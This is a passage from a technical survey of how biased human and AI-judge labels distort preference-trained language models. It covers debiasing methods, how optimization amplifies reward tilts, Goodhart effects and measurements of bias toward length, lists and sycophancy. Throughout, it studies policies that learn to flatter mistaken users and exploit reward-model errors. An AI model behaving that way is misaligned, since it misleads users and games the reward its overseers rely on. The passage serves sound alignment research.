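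| Reference | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Share of DPO's shift removed | 89% | 81% | 95% | 93% |

BA-DPO also stayed closer to the reference policy, with about two thirds of DPO's KL divergence. After the signatures were removed from the responses, a separate reward model gave the two methods similar scores.

A version with an extra bias parameter for each labeler produced almost the same policy, as the theory predicts. Its bias estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted values. A developer could use such estimates to find labelers with unusual biases, but estimating the biases doesn't improve the policy.

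BA-DPO removed less of the bias toward Black-coded names in the smaller model because a third of the labelers had the opposite bias, and their votes partly canceled the others'. On pairs that differed only in the name, labelers chose the Black-coded side with log-odds of 0.70, although the average planted bias was 1.13. The fitted bias was 0.62 to 0.68, so some of the preference stayed in the policy.

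Group-DRO, a method that gives extra weight to the groups of labelers that the model fits worst, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift because it responds to differences between groups, and most of this bias was common to all of them. BA-DPO misses any feature the developer doesn't declare. When the researchers declared only one of the two name features, BA-DPO left the bias from the other in the policy and removed only part of the bias from the declared one.

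How much bias BA-DPO removes also depends on how the developer parameterizes the labelers' biases. One version has a separate parameter for the average bias, while another gives each labeler a free bias and has no such parameter. Both can represent the same models, but under plain gradient descent the average bias moves *m* times more slowly in the second version, where *m* is the number of labelers. In tests on real labels, the second version's average reached only 50% to 61% of the first's, so the policy learned more of the labelers' shared preference.

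### Length and formatting in real labels

Ferrara and colleagues tested human judgments using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four of 227 labelers. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Long responses won with log-odds of 0.99.

| Policy | Average tokens, 0.5B | Held-out gap, 0.5B | Average tokens, 8B | Held-out gap, 8B |
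|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added. The researchers don't claim that half is the correct amount, because long answers are sometimes better. They relied instead on the held-out gap, which is the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward at predicting new labels on pairs that differ in length, minus its accuracy on pairs that don't. DPO has a positive gap, which suggests that it has learned the labelers' preference for length. BA-DPO has a gap near zero. R-DPO, which penalizes length directly, produced shorter answers but has a negative gap, so it seems to have overcorrected.

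A gap near zero doesn't show that the bias is gone and the true reward remains. If long answers really were better, a perfect reward would also predict labels more accurately on pairs that differ in length. BA-DPO would remove part of that deserved reward, and the gap would still be near zero. On the larger model, the reward model used to rate the responses scored DPO at 6.5 and BA-DPO at 6.1, but its scores rose with length across all the methods, so they can't show whether BA-DPO removed true reward along with the bias.

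The effect of a bias also differs by feature. Responses with Markdown formatting won with log-odds of 0.98, almost the same as long responses. DPO made answers much longer but raised the rate of Markdown by at most 3.5 percentage points, which was within the variation between runs. It still produced a held-out gap of about 0.07 for Markdown, which BA-DPO closed almost entirely in the smaller model and by half in the larger one. A bias can therefore be present in the implicit reward before it is visible in the policy's outputs.

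### Why winning most comparisons isn't enough

Shapira and colleagues approach the same problem without assuming that the bias has one fixed size. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, directly compare the two groups. The researchers define the mixed-pair bias as the average log-odds with which the agreeing response wins:

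$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *y*<sub>1</sub> is an agreeing response and *y*<sub>0</sub> a correcting one, both drawn from the reference policy. If the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, *B* is exactly the reward tilt toward agreement. For a judge that follows the biased formula above, *B* equals θ plus the true average advantage of agreeing responses. That advantage is usually negative when the user is wrong. If corrections are better by 1.5 on average and θ = 1, the tilt is −0.5, so the learned reward still favors corrections, but only a third as strongly as it should.

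If the labels don't follow a Bradley–Terry model, *B* and the reward tilt can differ. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is at least *B* − ε/(δ(1−δ)), where ε here is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ. With an average error of 0.02 and probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, a *B* above 0.22 guarantees a positive tilt. With the same average error but some probabilities as extreme as 0.01, *B* must exceed 2, so the guarantee is rarely useful.

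A labeler can prefer agreement in most mixed pairs and still produce a negative tilt, because log-odds give great weight to near-certain losses. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose one agreeing response competes with many corrections, and training uses only these mixed pairs. The agreeing response wins against 90% of the corrections with probability 0.6. The remaining 10% are excellent, and it beats those with probability 0.01. The agreeing response wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds are

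$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) = -0.09$$

The learned reward therefore favors corrections on average. Now flip 20% of the labels at random. The two probabilities become 0.56 and 0.206, and the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.24 + 0.1 \times (-1.35) = +0.08$$

The tilt now favors agreement, even though the flips were unrelated to agreement and the preferred response stayed the same in every comparison. Random flips shrink large log-odds much more than small ones, so they removed most of the evidence for the excellent corrections and left the mild preferences mostly intact. Random noise can thus create a tilt toward a feature when responses with that feature win many comparisons narrowly and lose a few by a wide margin.

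The average tilt determines the direction of training only when optimization pressure is weak, so a positive tilt doesn't always make the policy agree more. If the reference policy agrees with the user half the time, training on the clean labels at β = 1 cuts that rate to 9%. With the random flips, the same training cuts it only to 48%. The main harm in this example is that the policy barely learns to correct the user.

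### Correcting a judge with gold labels

In the biased-judge model, a few labels from someone known to be unbiased remove the ambiguity. Setting that person's θ to 0 determines the feature's reward, and the difference between the two sets of labels then gives the judge's bias. Ferrara and colleagues mention this as future work. Near a tie, the log-odds estimated from *n* labels have a standard error of about 2/√*n*, so 400 unbiased labels on pairs that differ only in the feature would measure its true reward to within about 0.1.

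Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, developed a method that doesn't require the developer to name the feature. The judge labels a large set of *N* pairs, and people label a smaller set of *n* pairs, which the judge labels too. Debiased DPO then uses the judge's loss on the large set and subtracts the judge's measured error on the small one:

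$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i^{\text{judge}} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j^{\text{judge}} - \ell_j^{\text{gold}}\big]$$

Here ℓ is the DPO loss under the judge's label or the gold label. The weights *w* correct for any difference between the models that wrote the responses in the two sets, and all equal 1 if the small set is a random sample of the same kind of pair. On average, the two judge terms cancel, leaving only the loss on the gold labels. In the example from the previous section, where the judge reversed 40% of the labels that favored the shorter response, this loss recovers the true preference of 60% for both kinds of pair, given enough labels.

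Like rDPO's loss, this loss has no lower bound. On a gold pair where the judge disagrees with the person, the bracketed term equals the policy's margin for the person's choice, so the loss keeps falling as that margin grows.

Xia and colleagues bound how much true reward the trained policy loses compared with the best one. Written with β as optimization pressure, and leaving out a constant, the bound is

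$$\beta\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right]$$

where *v* measures the complexity of the set of possible policies, ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, and the last term is the error in estimating the weights. With gold labels alone, the bound would be on the order of β√(*v*/*n*). A judge that disagrees with people on 20% of pairs thus makes each gold label about five times as valuable. If *N* is 20,000 and ν is 0.2, the first two terms are equal at *n* = 4,000. With fewer gold labels than that, extra judge labels bring little improvement. With more, extra gold labels bring little unless the developer also collects more judge labels.

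The theory requires the disagreement rate ν to be small on every pair, which is stricter than it looks because ν includes ordinary differences of opinion. If people prefer a response 60% of the time and an unbiased judge independently picks it 60% of the time, their labels disagree 48% of the time. The theory also requires the reference policy's probabilities to stay above a fixed minimum, which is unrealistic for long texts because almost any particular response is extremely unlikely. The weights are ratios of such probabilities, so they're probably unstable when different models wrote the two sets of responses.

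### Random flips and a real judge in the gold-label tests

Although the paper is about biased feedback, most of its experiments flip 40% of the labels at random and then restore the correct labels on 20% of the pairs, so they test the correction against random errors. One experiment used a real weak judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model standing in for people. The two agreed on only 62% of pairs. The table compares dialogue results from both kinds of test, as win rates against the dataset's human-preferred responses at a sampling temperature of 0.1.

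| Source of wrong labels | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on gold labels only, for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed 92% of the gap between training on the mixed labels and training on gold labels for every pair when the errors were random flips, but only 60% when they came from the weak judge. The comparison is rough because different models evaluated the two experiments, but it suggests that real judging errors, which probably follow features of the responses, are harder to correct than random flips.

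None of these experiments includes a model trained only on the small gold set, so they don't show how much the judge's labels contributed. That matters to a developer who already has the gold labels and is deciding whether to add the judge's.

The second method, debiased IPO, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. It uses the judge to estimate the probability that the trained policy's response beats the reference policy's, then corrects that estimate with the gold labels. Its theoretical error depends on the judge's error multiplied by the error in the weights, so a large error in one matters less when the other is small. In a test where the judge agreed with a stronger model on 78% of pairs, debiased IPO won 79.0% of comparisons on summaries at a temperature of 0.1. Ordinary IPO trained on the mixed labels won 77.6%, and IPO trained on gold labels for every pair won 84.3%. At a temperature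 of 1, debiased IPO won only 67.8%, while an older IPO variant with no correction won 74.6%.

### Choosing the rate of a feature directly

A developer without gold labels can still settle the ambiguity by deciding how often the policy should show the feature. Ferrara and colleagues call this target anchoring. To change the probability of a feature from *p* to *t*, the developer adds a fixed amount to its reward:

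$$c = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The 8-billion-parameter DPO policy signed with a woman-coded name 96.7% of the time. At an optimization pressure of 10, lowering that rate to 50% requires *c* = −0.34. This needn't worsen the fit to the labels, because an opposite change in the biases can offset it.

The researchers tested a version of this on the smaller DPO policy without labels. They took the policy's own signed answers and made pairs that differed in only one feature of the name. They trained on each pair in both orders, so the pairs contained no preference, and added a fixed offset to the loss to move the policy toward the target. The calculated offset left the rates near 0.75, so they calibrated a larger one. Over three runs, the probability of a woman-coded name fell from 0.96 to 0.50, and that of a Black-coded name from 0.99 to 0.47, with no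 clear change in answer length or judged quality.

Balancing the probabilities didn't fully balance the text that the policy produced. In one run with balanced probabilities, 69% of the sampled signatures still had names coded as both Black and female, because sampling concentrated on a few names. Developers who use this method should check the outputs as well as the probabilities.

Target anchoring also needs a defensible target rate. One half is a natural choice for two groups of names, but there is no natural rate for long answers or Markdown. For those features, BA-DPO uses the reference policy's rate, which comes from the policy's earlier training and may itself be wrong.

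## How optimization enlarges a bias in the reward

A modest bias in the reward can lead the trained policy to show the favored behavior nearly always. In Ferrara and colleagues' test with planted names, a labeling bias of about 1 in log-odds led the DPO policies to choose woman-coded names almost every time. How much a behavior changes depends on the size of the bias, the optimization pressure, and the responses that the reference policy already produces. Shapira and colleagues derive exact formulas for this change.

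### The change in a behavior as a covariance

Let *g*(*x*, *y*) measure some behavior of a response, for example 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective reweights every response by e<sup>βr</sup>. The new average of *g* is therefore the reference policy's average of *g* e<sup>βr</sup>, divided by its average of e<sup>βr</sup>. Subtracting the old average leaves

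$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

Optimization makes a behavior more common on a prompt exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with e<sup>βr</sup> among the reference policy's responses to that prompt. The reason for the high reward doesn't matter. If the correct answers to a prompt happen to be longer than the incorrect ones, training on a reward that depends only on correctness will still lengthen the answers.

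Training multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no behavior by *m*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of e<sup>βr</sup> over responses that show the behavior and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the average over those that don't. If a feature adds 1 to the reward and is unrelated to the rest of the reward, the multiplier is e<sup>β</sup>. At β = 5, a feature present in half of the reference policy's responses would appear in 99.3% of the trained policy's responses.

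### Weak pressure and rare extreme rewards

When β is small, e<sup>βr</sup> is close to 1 + βr, and the change in behavior is approximately β times the covariance between *g* and the reward. For a yes-or-no behavior with reference rate *p*, this equals β*p*(1−*p*) times the reward tilt. With a tilt of 1 and a rate of 50%, the approximation predicts a rise of 5 points at β = 0.2, which is almost exact. At β = 3 it predicts 75 points, but the true rise is 45. The approximation predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance is positive on average over a set of prompts, the behavior increases on that set for every β below some threshold.

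Above the threshold, the direction can reverse. The average of e<sup>βr</sup> gives more weight to the highest rewards as β grows, so a few extreme responses can outweigh the tilt. Swapping the two groups in one of the paper's counterexamples shows how this can increase agreement with users' mistakes. Suppose that every correction has a reward of 1, while 99% of the agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 5. The average reward of agreement is 0.05, so the tilt favors corrections. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the trained policy agrees 40% of the time at β = 0.5, 48% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 2.

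A lemma in the paper's appendix explains the reversal. As β rises, a behavior changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the policy trained at the current β, not under the reference policy. Training makes the rare high-scoring responses common, so they count for more in that covariance and eventually determine its sign. Random errors cause similar overoptimization when they happen to favor a rare format, but this reversal doesn't require any error in the reward model's fit.

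### Best-of-N selection depends only on rank

For best-of-N selection, let *U*(*y*) be the share of reference responses whose reward is no higher than that of *y*. If no two responses tie, the change in a behavior is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Selecting the best of *N* responses multiplies the probability of each response by *N U*<sup>N−1</sup>, where *U* is the fraction of responses that the reward ranks below it. With *N* = 4, the top-ranked response becomes four times as likely and a median response becomes half as likely. The formula depends only on rank, so a reward that puts wrong answers ahead by 0.1 does as much harm as one that puts them ahead by 10, as long as both produce the same order. The formula also describes the sampling procedure exactly, whereas real algorithms only approximate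 the formula for KL-penalized training.

### Behaviors the reference policy never shows

For a yes-or-no behavior, the covariance contains the factor *p*(1−*p*). This factor is zero if the reference policy always or never shows the behavior, so no amount of reward can make the behavior more common. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization can amplify agreement with mistaken users very little if the reference policy confidently gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

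A behavior that is rare before training is much less safe than one that never occurs, because optimization can make it common. If one response in 1,000 shows a feature that adds 3 to the reward, the ideal trained policy shows it 2% of the time at β = 1 and 99.4% of the time at β = 4. Best-of-N amplifies the feature less here, because it can only choose among responses it has drawn. At N = 16, the feature appears in at most 1.6% of selected responses, however strongly the reward favors it. Practical reinforcement learning probably falls between the two. It also learns only from responses it samples, but each round of training makes the feature more common in the next sample.

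### A random judge and a biased judge with equal error rates

An invented example shows what the formulas imply for two judges with the same error rate. Suppose each response is either correct or wrong and either long or short, and the reference policy produces the four combinations equally often. The true reward depends only on correctness. Each judge picks the wrong response in 20% of the pairs that differ in correctness.

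Judge R makes random errors, so its labels fit a reward of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for correctness and 0 for length. Judge S follows a Bradley–Terry model with a reward of 2.44 for correctness and 3 for length. It errs on 0.4% of pairs when the correct response is longer, 8% when the lengths match, and 64% when the correct response is shorter, for an average error rate of 20%.

After training at β = 1, 50% of the responses are long under Judge R and 95% under Judge S. The share of wrong answers depends on what the reference policy offers for a given prompt:

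| Reference policy's responses | Judge R, β = 1 | Judge S, β = 1 | Judge R, β = 4 | Judge S, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds, equally common | 20% | 8% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| Only short correct and long wrong, equally common | 20% | 64% | 0.4% | 90% |
| The same, but 1% long correct and 1% short wrong | 20% | 55% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

In the first row, the biased judge produces the more accurate policy. Length and correctness are independent there, so the bonus for length multiplies the weight of correct and wrong answers by the same factor and doesn't change the odds of a correct answer. Judge S's reward for correctness is larger than Judge R's because Judge S rarely errs when length doesn't mislead it. The bias does make the answers much longer. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy at β = 1 is 0.92, and more than half of that comes from the change in length.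 A developer who holds the divergence at a fixed level would therefore get less correctness than the same reward for correctness would give without the length bonus.

In the second row, each correct answer is short and each wrong one is long, and Judge S's reward scores the wrong answer 0.56 higher. Greater optimization pressure increases the harm from Judge S's errors but almost eliminates the harm from Judge R's. Best-of-N selection with N = 4 would return a wrong answer 94% of the time under Judge S and 6% under Judge R.

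The third row shows that a small share of long correct answers can remove the conflict. These answers outscore everything else under Judge S, so strong optimization pressure makes the policy favor them even if they are only 1% of the reference policy's responses. At β = 1, however, the policy is still less accurate than the reference policy, which is wrong half the time. A bias toward a feature therefore reduces correctness only slightly when the feature is unrelated to correctness, or when some correct responses have the feature and the pressure is high enough to make the policy favor them.

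When a user is mistaken, no response can both endorse the user's belief and be correct, so every such prompt belongs in the second row.

### Measured tilts toward agreement

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favor agreement with a mistaken user. They used questions from standard benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure"), and in others, the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 responses.

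The reward favored corrections on most prompts, but agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40%. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The average effect of training depends on the relative size of the score gaps in these two groups of prompts and on how often the reference policy agrees in each group.

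The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different policy. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on those with a negative tilt. This supports the theory, but the test isn't very demanding because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses. An open-source, PPO-trained version of the policy also agreed with users more than the model it was trained from. That comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers used an existing trained model and didn't vary the reward.

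These reward models learned from human comparisons, not from an AI judge's labels. The two sets of instructions may also have produced responses that differ in style. The researchers didn't control for length or positive tone, so some of the measured tilt may come from the models scoring encouraging answers higher. Also, 64 responses are too few to rule out the reversal described above, because a kind of response that makes up 1% of the agreeing ones would be missing from such a sample about half the time.

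The theory assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can represent any scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment, it predicted the direction of the policy's shift correctly but overstated its size. With a tilt of about 1 and an optimization pressure of 10, the exact solution would use woman-coded names more than 99.9% of the time, but the larger DPO policy used them 96.7% of the time.

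### Penalizing the feature

The odds formula also gives the smallest penalty that stops a behavior from growing. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary trained policy, in KL divergence, that shows the behavior no more often than the reference policy does. They prove that training with a penalty on the behavior produces it, and that the size of the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

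The paper doesn't test this penalty. In the two-judge example, the penalty removes Judge S's whole length bonus of 3 when all four kinds of response are equally common. When the only responses are short correct answers and long wrong ones, the formula gives a penalty of 0.56, just enough to leave the two equally likely. The policy is then no better or worse than the reference policy, whereas a penalty of 3 would have made it correct 92% of the time. The penalty is meant only to keep optimization from amplifying a bias, which is a weaker goal than removing the bias from the reward. It also requires a detector for the behavior, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

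Penalizing one feature of a response can increase another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the response. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and their accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

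The covariance formula suggests a reason. At low pressure, confidence changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward minus λ times its covariance with length. If confident answers are shorter, perhaps because hedging takes words, confidence has a negative covariance with length, and the length penalty pushes confidence up.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a penalty removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, because the shift appears only in the new policy's responses. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing reward biases and found none with enough reported evidence to determine which had happened. To find out, a developer would have to use the corrected reward to train a policy or select responses, then measure several features of the output, not just the penalized one.

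### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The formulas for KL-penalized training, unlike the best-of-N formula, assume that the average of e<sup>βr</sup> is finite. Rewards have a heavy tail if the chance of a reward above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. In that case the average is infinite for every positive β, and the KL-penalized objective has no finite maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail badly in this case.

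Suppose the reference policy's rewards exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*³ for every *t* above 1. A new policy could give 1% of its probability to responses that score above 1,000, which the reference policy produces once in a billion. This would raise the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. The new policy could instead give 0.001% of its probability to responses that score above a million, which would raise the average by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.

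If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward, this gain in reward brings almost no gain in true quality, because the new policy behaves like the reference policy at least 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the learned reward is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and almost no divergence from the reference policy, yet are no better than it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

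The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. The researchers think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty weight, reward and divergence would both grow, and quality might grow too. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence, where making rare exploits more severe would increase the reward more than improving ordinary answers would.

Errors that are independent of quality do no such harm when their tails are light. If the learned reward is the sum of true quality *V* and an independent error *X*, then e<sup>β(V+X)</sup> = e<sup>βV</sup>e<sup>βX</sup>, and the factor e<sup>βX</sup> cancels when we compute the new distribution of *V*. At the same β, the policy is therefore exactly as good as if the reward contained no error. The first row of the two-judge table is an example. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions,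 if quality has no upper limit, it grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary responses looked approximately normally distributed, but the larger model's scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. The best one raised the reward by only 1.9, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by 0.02. This suggests that these models' errors have light tails, though a stronger search might find worse outliers.

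### Errors that depend on quality

A judge's consistent bias toward a yes-or-no feature adds the same bonus every time, so the bias can't have a heavy tail. The danger comes from dependence between the feature and quality, as in the second row of the table. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that dependence explains why policies overoptimize reward models whose scores have light tails.

An error can depend on quality even if it averages to zero at every level of quality. In an example from the same paper, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one unit of average quality and is zero for all others. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from large positive errors on middling responses. According to the paper, the average quality of responses that score above a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. A direct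 calculation gives 1, because the best of the middling responses need the smallest error to reach the threshold. Either way, quality stops improving while the reward keeps rising.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption altogether. When quality and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the average quality of responses whose reward exceeds a high threshold *m* is about

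$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

The numerator is the covariance between quality and the learned reward, so the sign agrees with Shapira and colleagues' formula. If quality varies more than the error does, the numerator is always positive, and stronger selection improves quality. The correlation between reward and quality still falls toward zero among the top responses, so a developer who checked only those responses might wrongly conclude that optimization had stopped helping.

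The variance condition is essential. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25*m*, so each extra point of reward lowers quality by a quarter of a point. This doesn't require a heavy tail, only an error that is large and negatively correlated with quality.

Errors that are both heavy-tailed and dependent on quality can do more harm. An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, reward and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly on bad responses, and quality falls to its minimum as the threshold rises. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster in their construction, so how errors relate to quality can matter more than how extreme the errors are. Once the threshold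 is ten times the smallest possible error, average quality is about 1/100 with a tail exponent of 3 and about 1/1,000 with an exponent of 4.

### Stricter penalties

Some researchers have replaced the KL divergence with measures that increase more sharply when a policy makes rare responses more likely, such as the χ² divergence, which is the reference policy's average of (π/π<sub>ref</sub>)², minus 1. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that gives 1% of its probability to one-in-a-billion responses has a KL divergence of 0.15 and a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

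*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a χ² penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The proof again uses a covariance, since a policy's gain in any quantity equals that quantity's covariance with the ratio π/π<sub>ref</sub> under the reference policy. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ratio is √χ². Let ρ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the reference policy, and σ the standard deviation of the learned reward. The part of the learned reward unrelated to the true reward can then contribute at most σ√((1−ρ²)χ²) to the gain, and anything beyond that is real improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the matching penalty strength as σ√(1−ρ²), which shrinks to zero as the learned reward becomes accurate. In the 2024 paper's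 tests on benchmark environments for reward hacking, the χ² penalty often reached a higher true reward than the KL penalty and was less sensitive to its weight.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence as a limiting case and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a cap on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also caps the gain in learned reward. The best policy under such a cap gives no probability to responses with rewards below a threshold and weights the rest by a power of how far their reward exceeds it, instead of by an exponential. They also show that under best-of-N selection, the learned reward grows no faster than a power of log N.

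Ordinary reward models seem to have light tails, so Zhang and colleagues created heavy-tailed scores for their experiments by raising the original scores to powers as high as 10, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores didn't rise steadily with the learned reward. The two moved together more closely under higher-order Rényi penalties. The theorem limits only the learned reward, so it keeps that reward from growing without limit but doesn't guarantee better answers.

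None of these penalties helps when the reward is negatively correlated with correctness. When all four kinds of response are equally common, Judge S's reward has a correlation of 0.63 with correctness, and the χ² guarantee applies. On prompts where every correct answer is short and every wrong one is long, the correlation is −1, and a stricter penalty only slows the policy's move toward the wrong answers.

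## Evidence that judges' consistent biases reach trained policies

A policy that writes more lists or longer answers after preference training may have learned to do so from a biased judge. There are two other possibilities, so an experiment has to separate three explanations:

- Label bias: the labels favored the feature more than it deserved.
- Real merit: responses with the feature were better, so an accurate judge would have favored them too.
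- A shortcut: the reward model came to favor the feature although the labels didn't. Wu's reward models, for example, scored long responses higher even after training on labels that carried no information.

Shapira and colleagues measured a reward tilt toward users who were mistaken, which rules out real merit, but the tilt could have come from the labels or from a shortcut. Other designs exclude other explanations:

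| Design | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often responses with the feature win in ordinary data | None | All three |
| Compare matched pairs that differ only in the feature, and have people vote on them | Real merit, if people are the standard | Label bias or a shortcut |
| Retrain the reward model without any pairs that contain the feature | A shortcut, if the preference disappears | Label bias or real merit |
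| Plant biased labels and compare with an unplanted control | Real merit and a shortcut, for the difference between the two | Whether real judges have this bias |
| Train a judge on a gold judge's labels | Label bias, and real merit if the gold score falls | Whether the gold judge is right |

Early research on length mostly used the design in the first row. Singhal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that length correlates with the labels in preference datasets and with the rewards learned from them, and that the trained policies write longer answers. Long answers often contain more information, so all three explanations fit these results. Later work mostly tried to control for length without settling where the preference came from. The AlpacaEval benchmark added a logistic regression that estimates each model's win rate at equal length, and ODIN (2024) trained a reward model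 to score length and quality separately.

### Matched pairs with human votes

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, structure (lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they built 100 pairs of responses that differ mainly in that feature. A language model first rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consists of these two rewrites, which cancels much of the side effect of rewriting. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority vote served as the standard.

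The researchers tested four public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordy version in 60.1%. Real merit explains most of the preference for lists, because people chose the list version about as often as the reward models did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of those pairs. But the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness and jargon.

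The judges chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models slightly less often than people. A model trained on these judges' labels would probably learn a preference for agreement that people don't share.

The rate at which reward models disagree with people includes both consistent bias and errors that have no direction. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version was 20.5 points. For a feature with exactly these values, the model would err in one direction on about 30% of pairs and in the other on about 9%. For sycophancy, the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, yet they chose the sycophantic response almost as often as people did.

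### Tracing the preference to the labels

All four reward models had learned from the same collection of preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. A response won 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in its pair to use a list, and 54.4% when it was the only one to use jargon. The models could therefore have learned these preferences from the labels. This doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because a response with a list may also have been better in other ways.

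The imbalance in favor of jargon is small, with log-odds of 0.18, but the reward models strongly favored jargon in the matched pairs. The researchers conclude that reward models turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences. Part of this gap probably comes from how they measured the preference. They recorded which response scored higher, so a learned bonus of 0.18 can produce a win rate near 100% on pairs that are otherwise equal.

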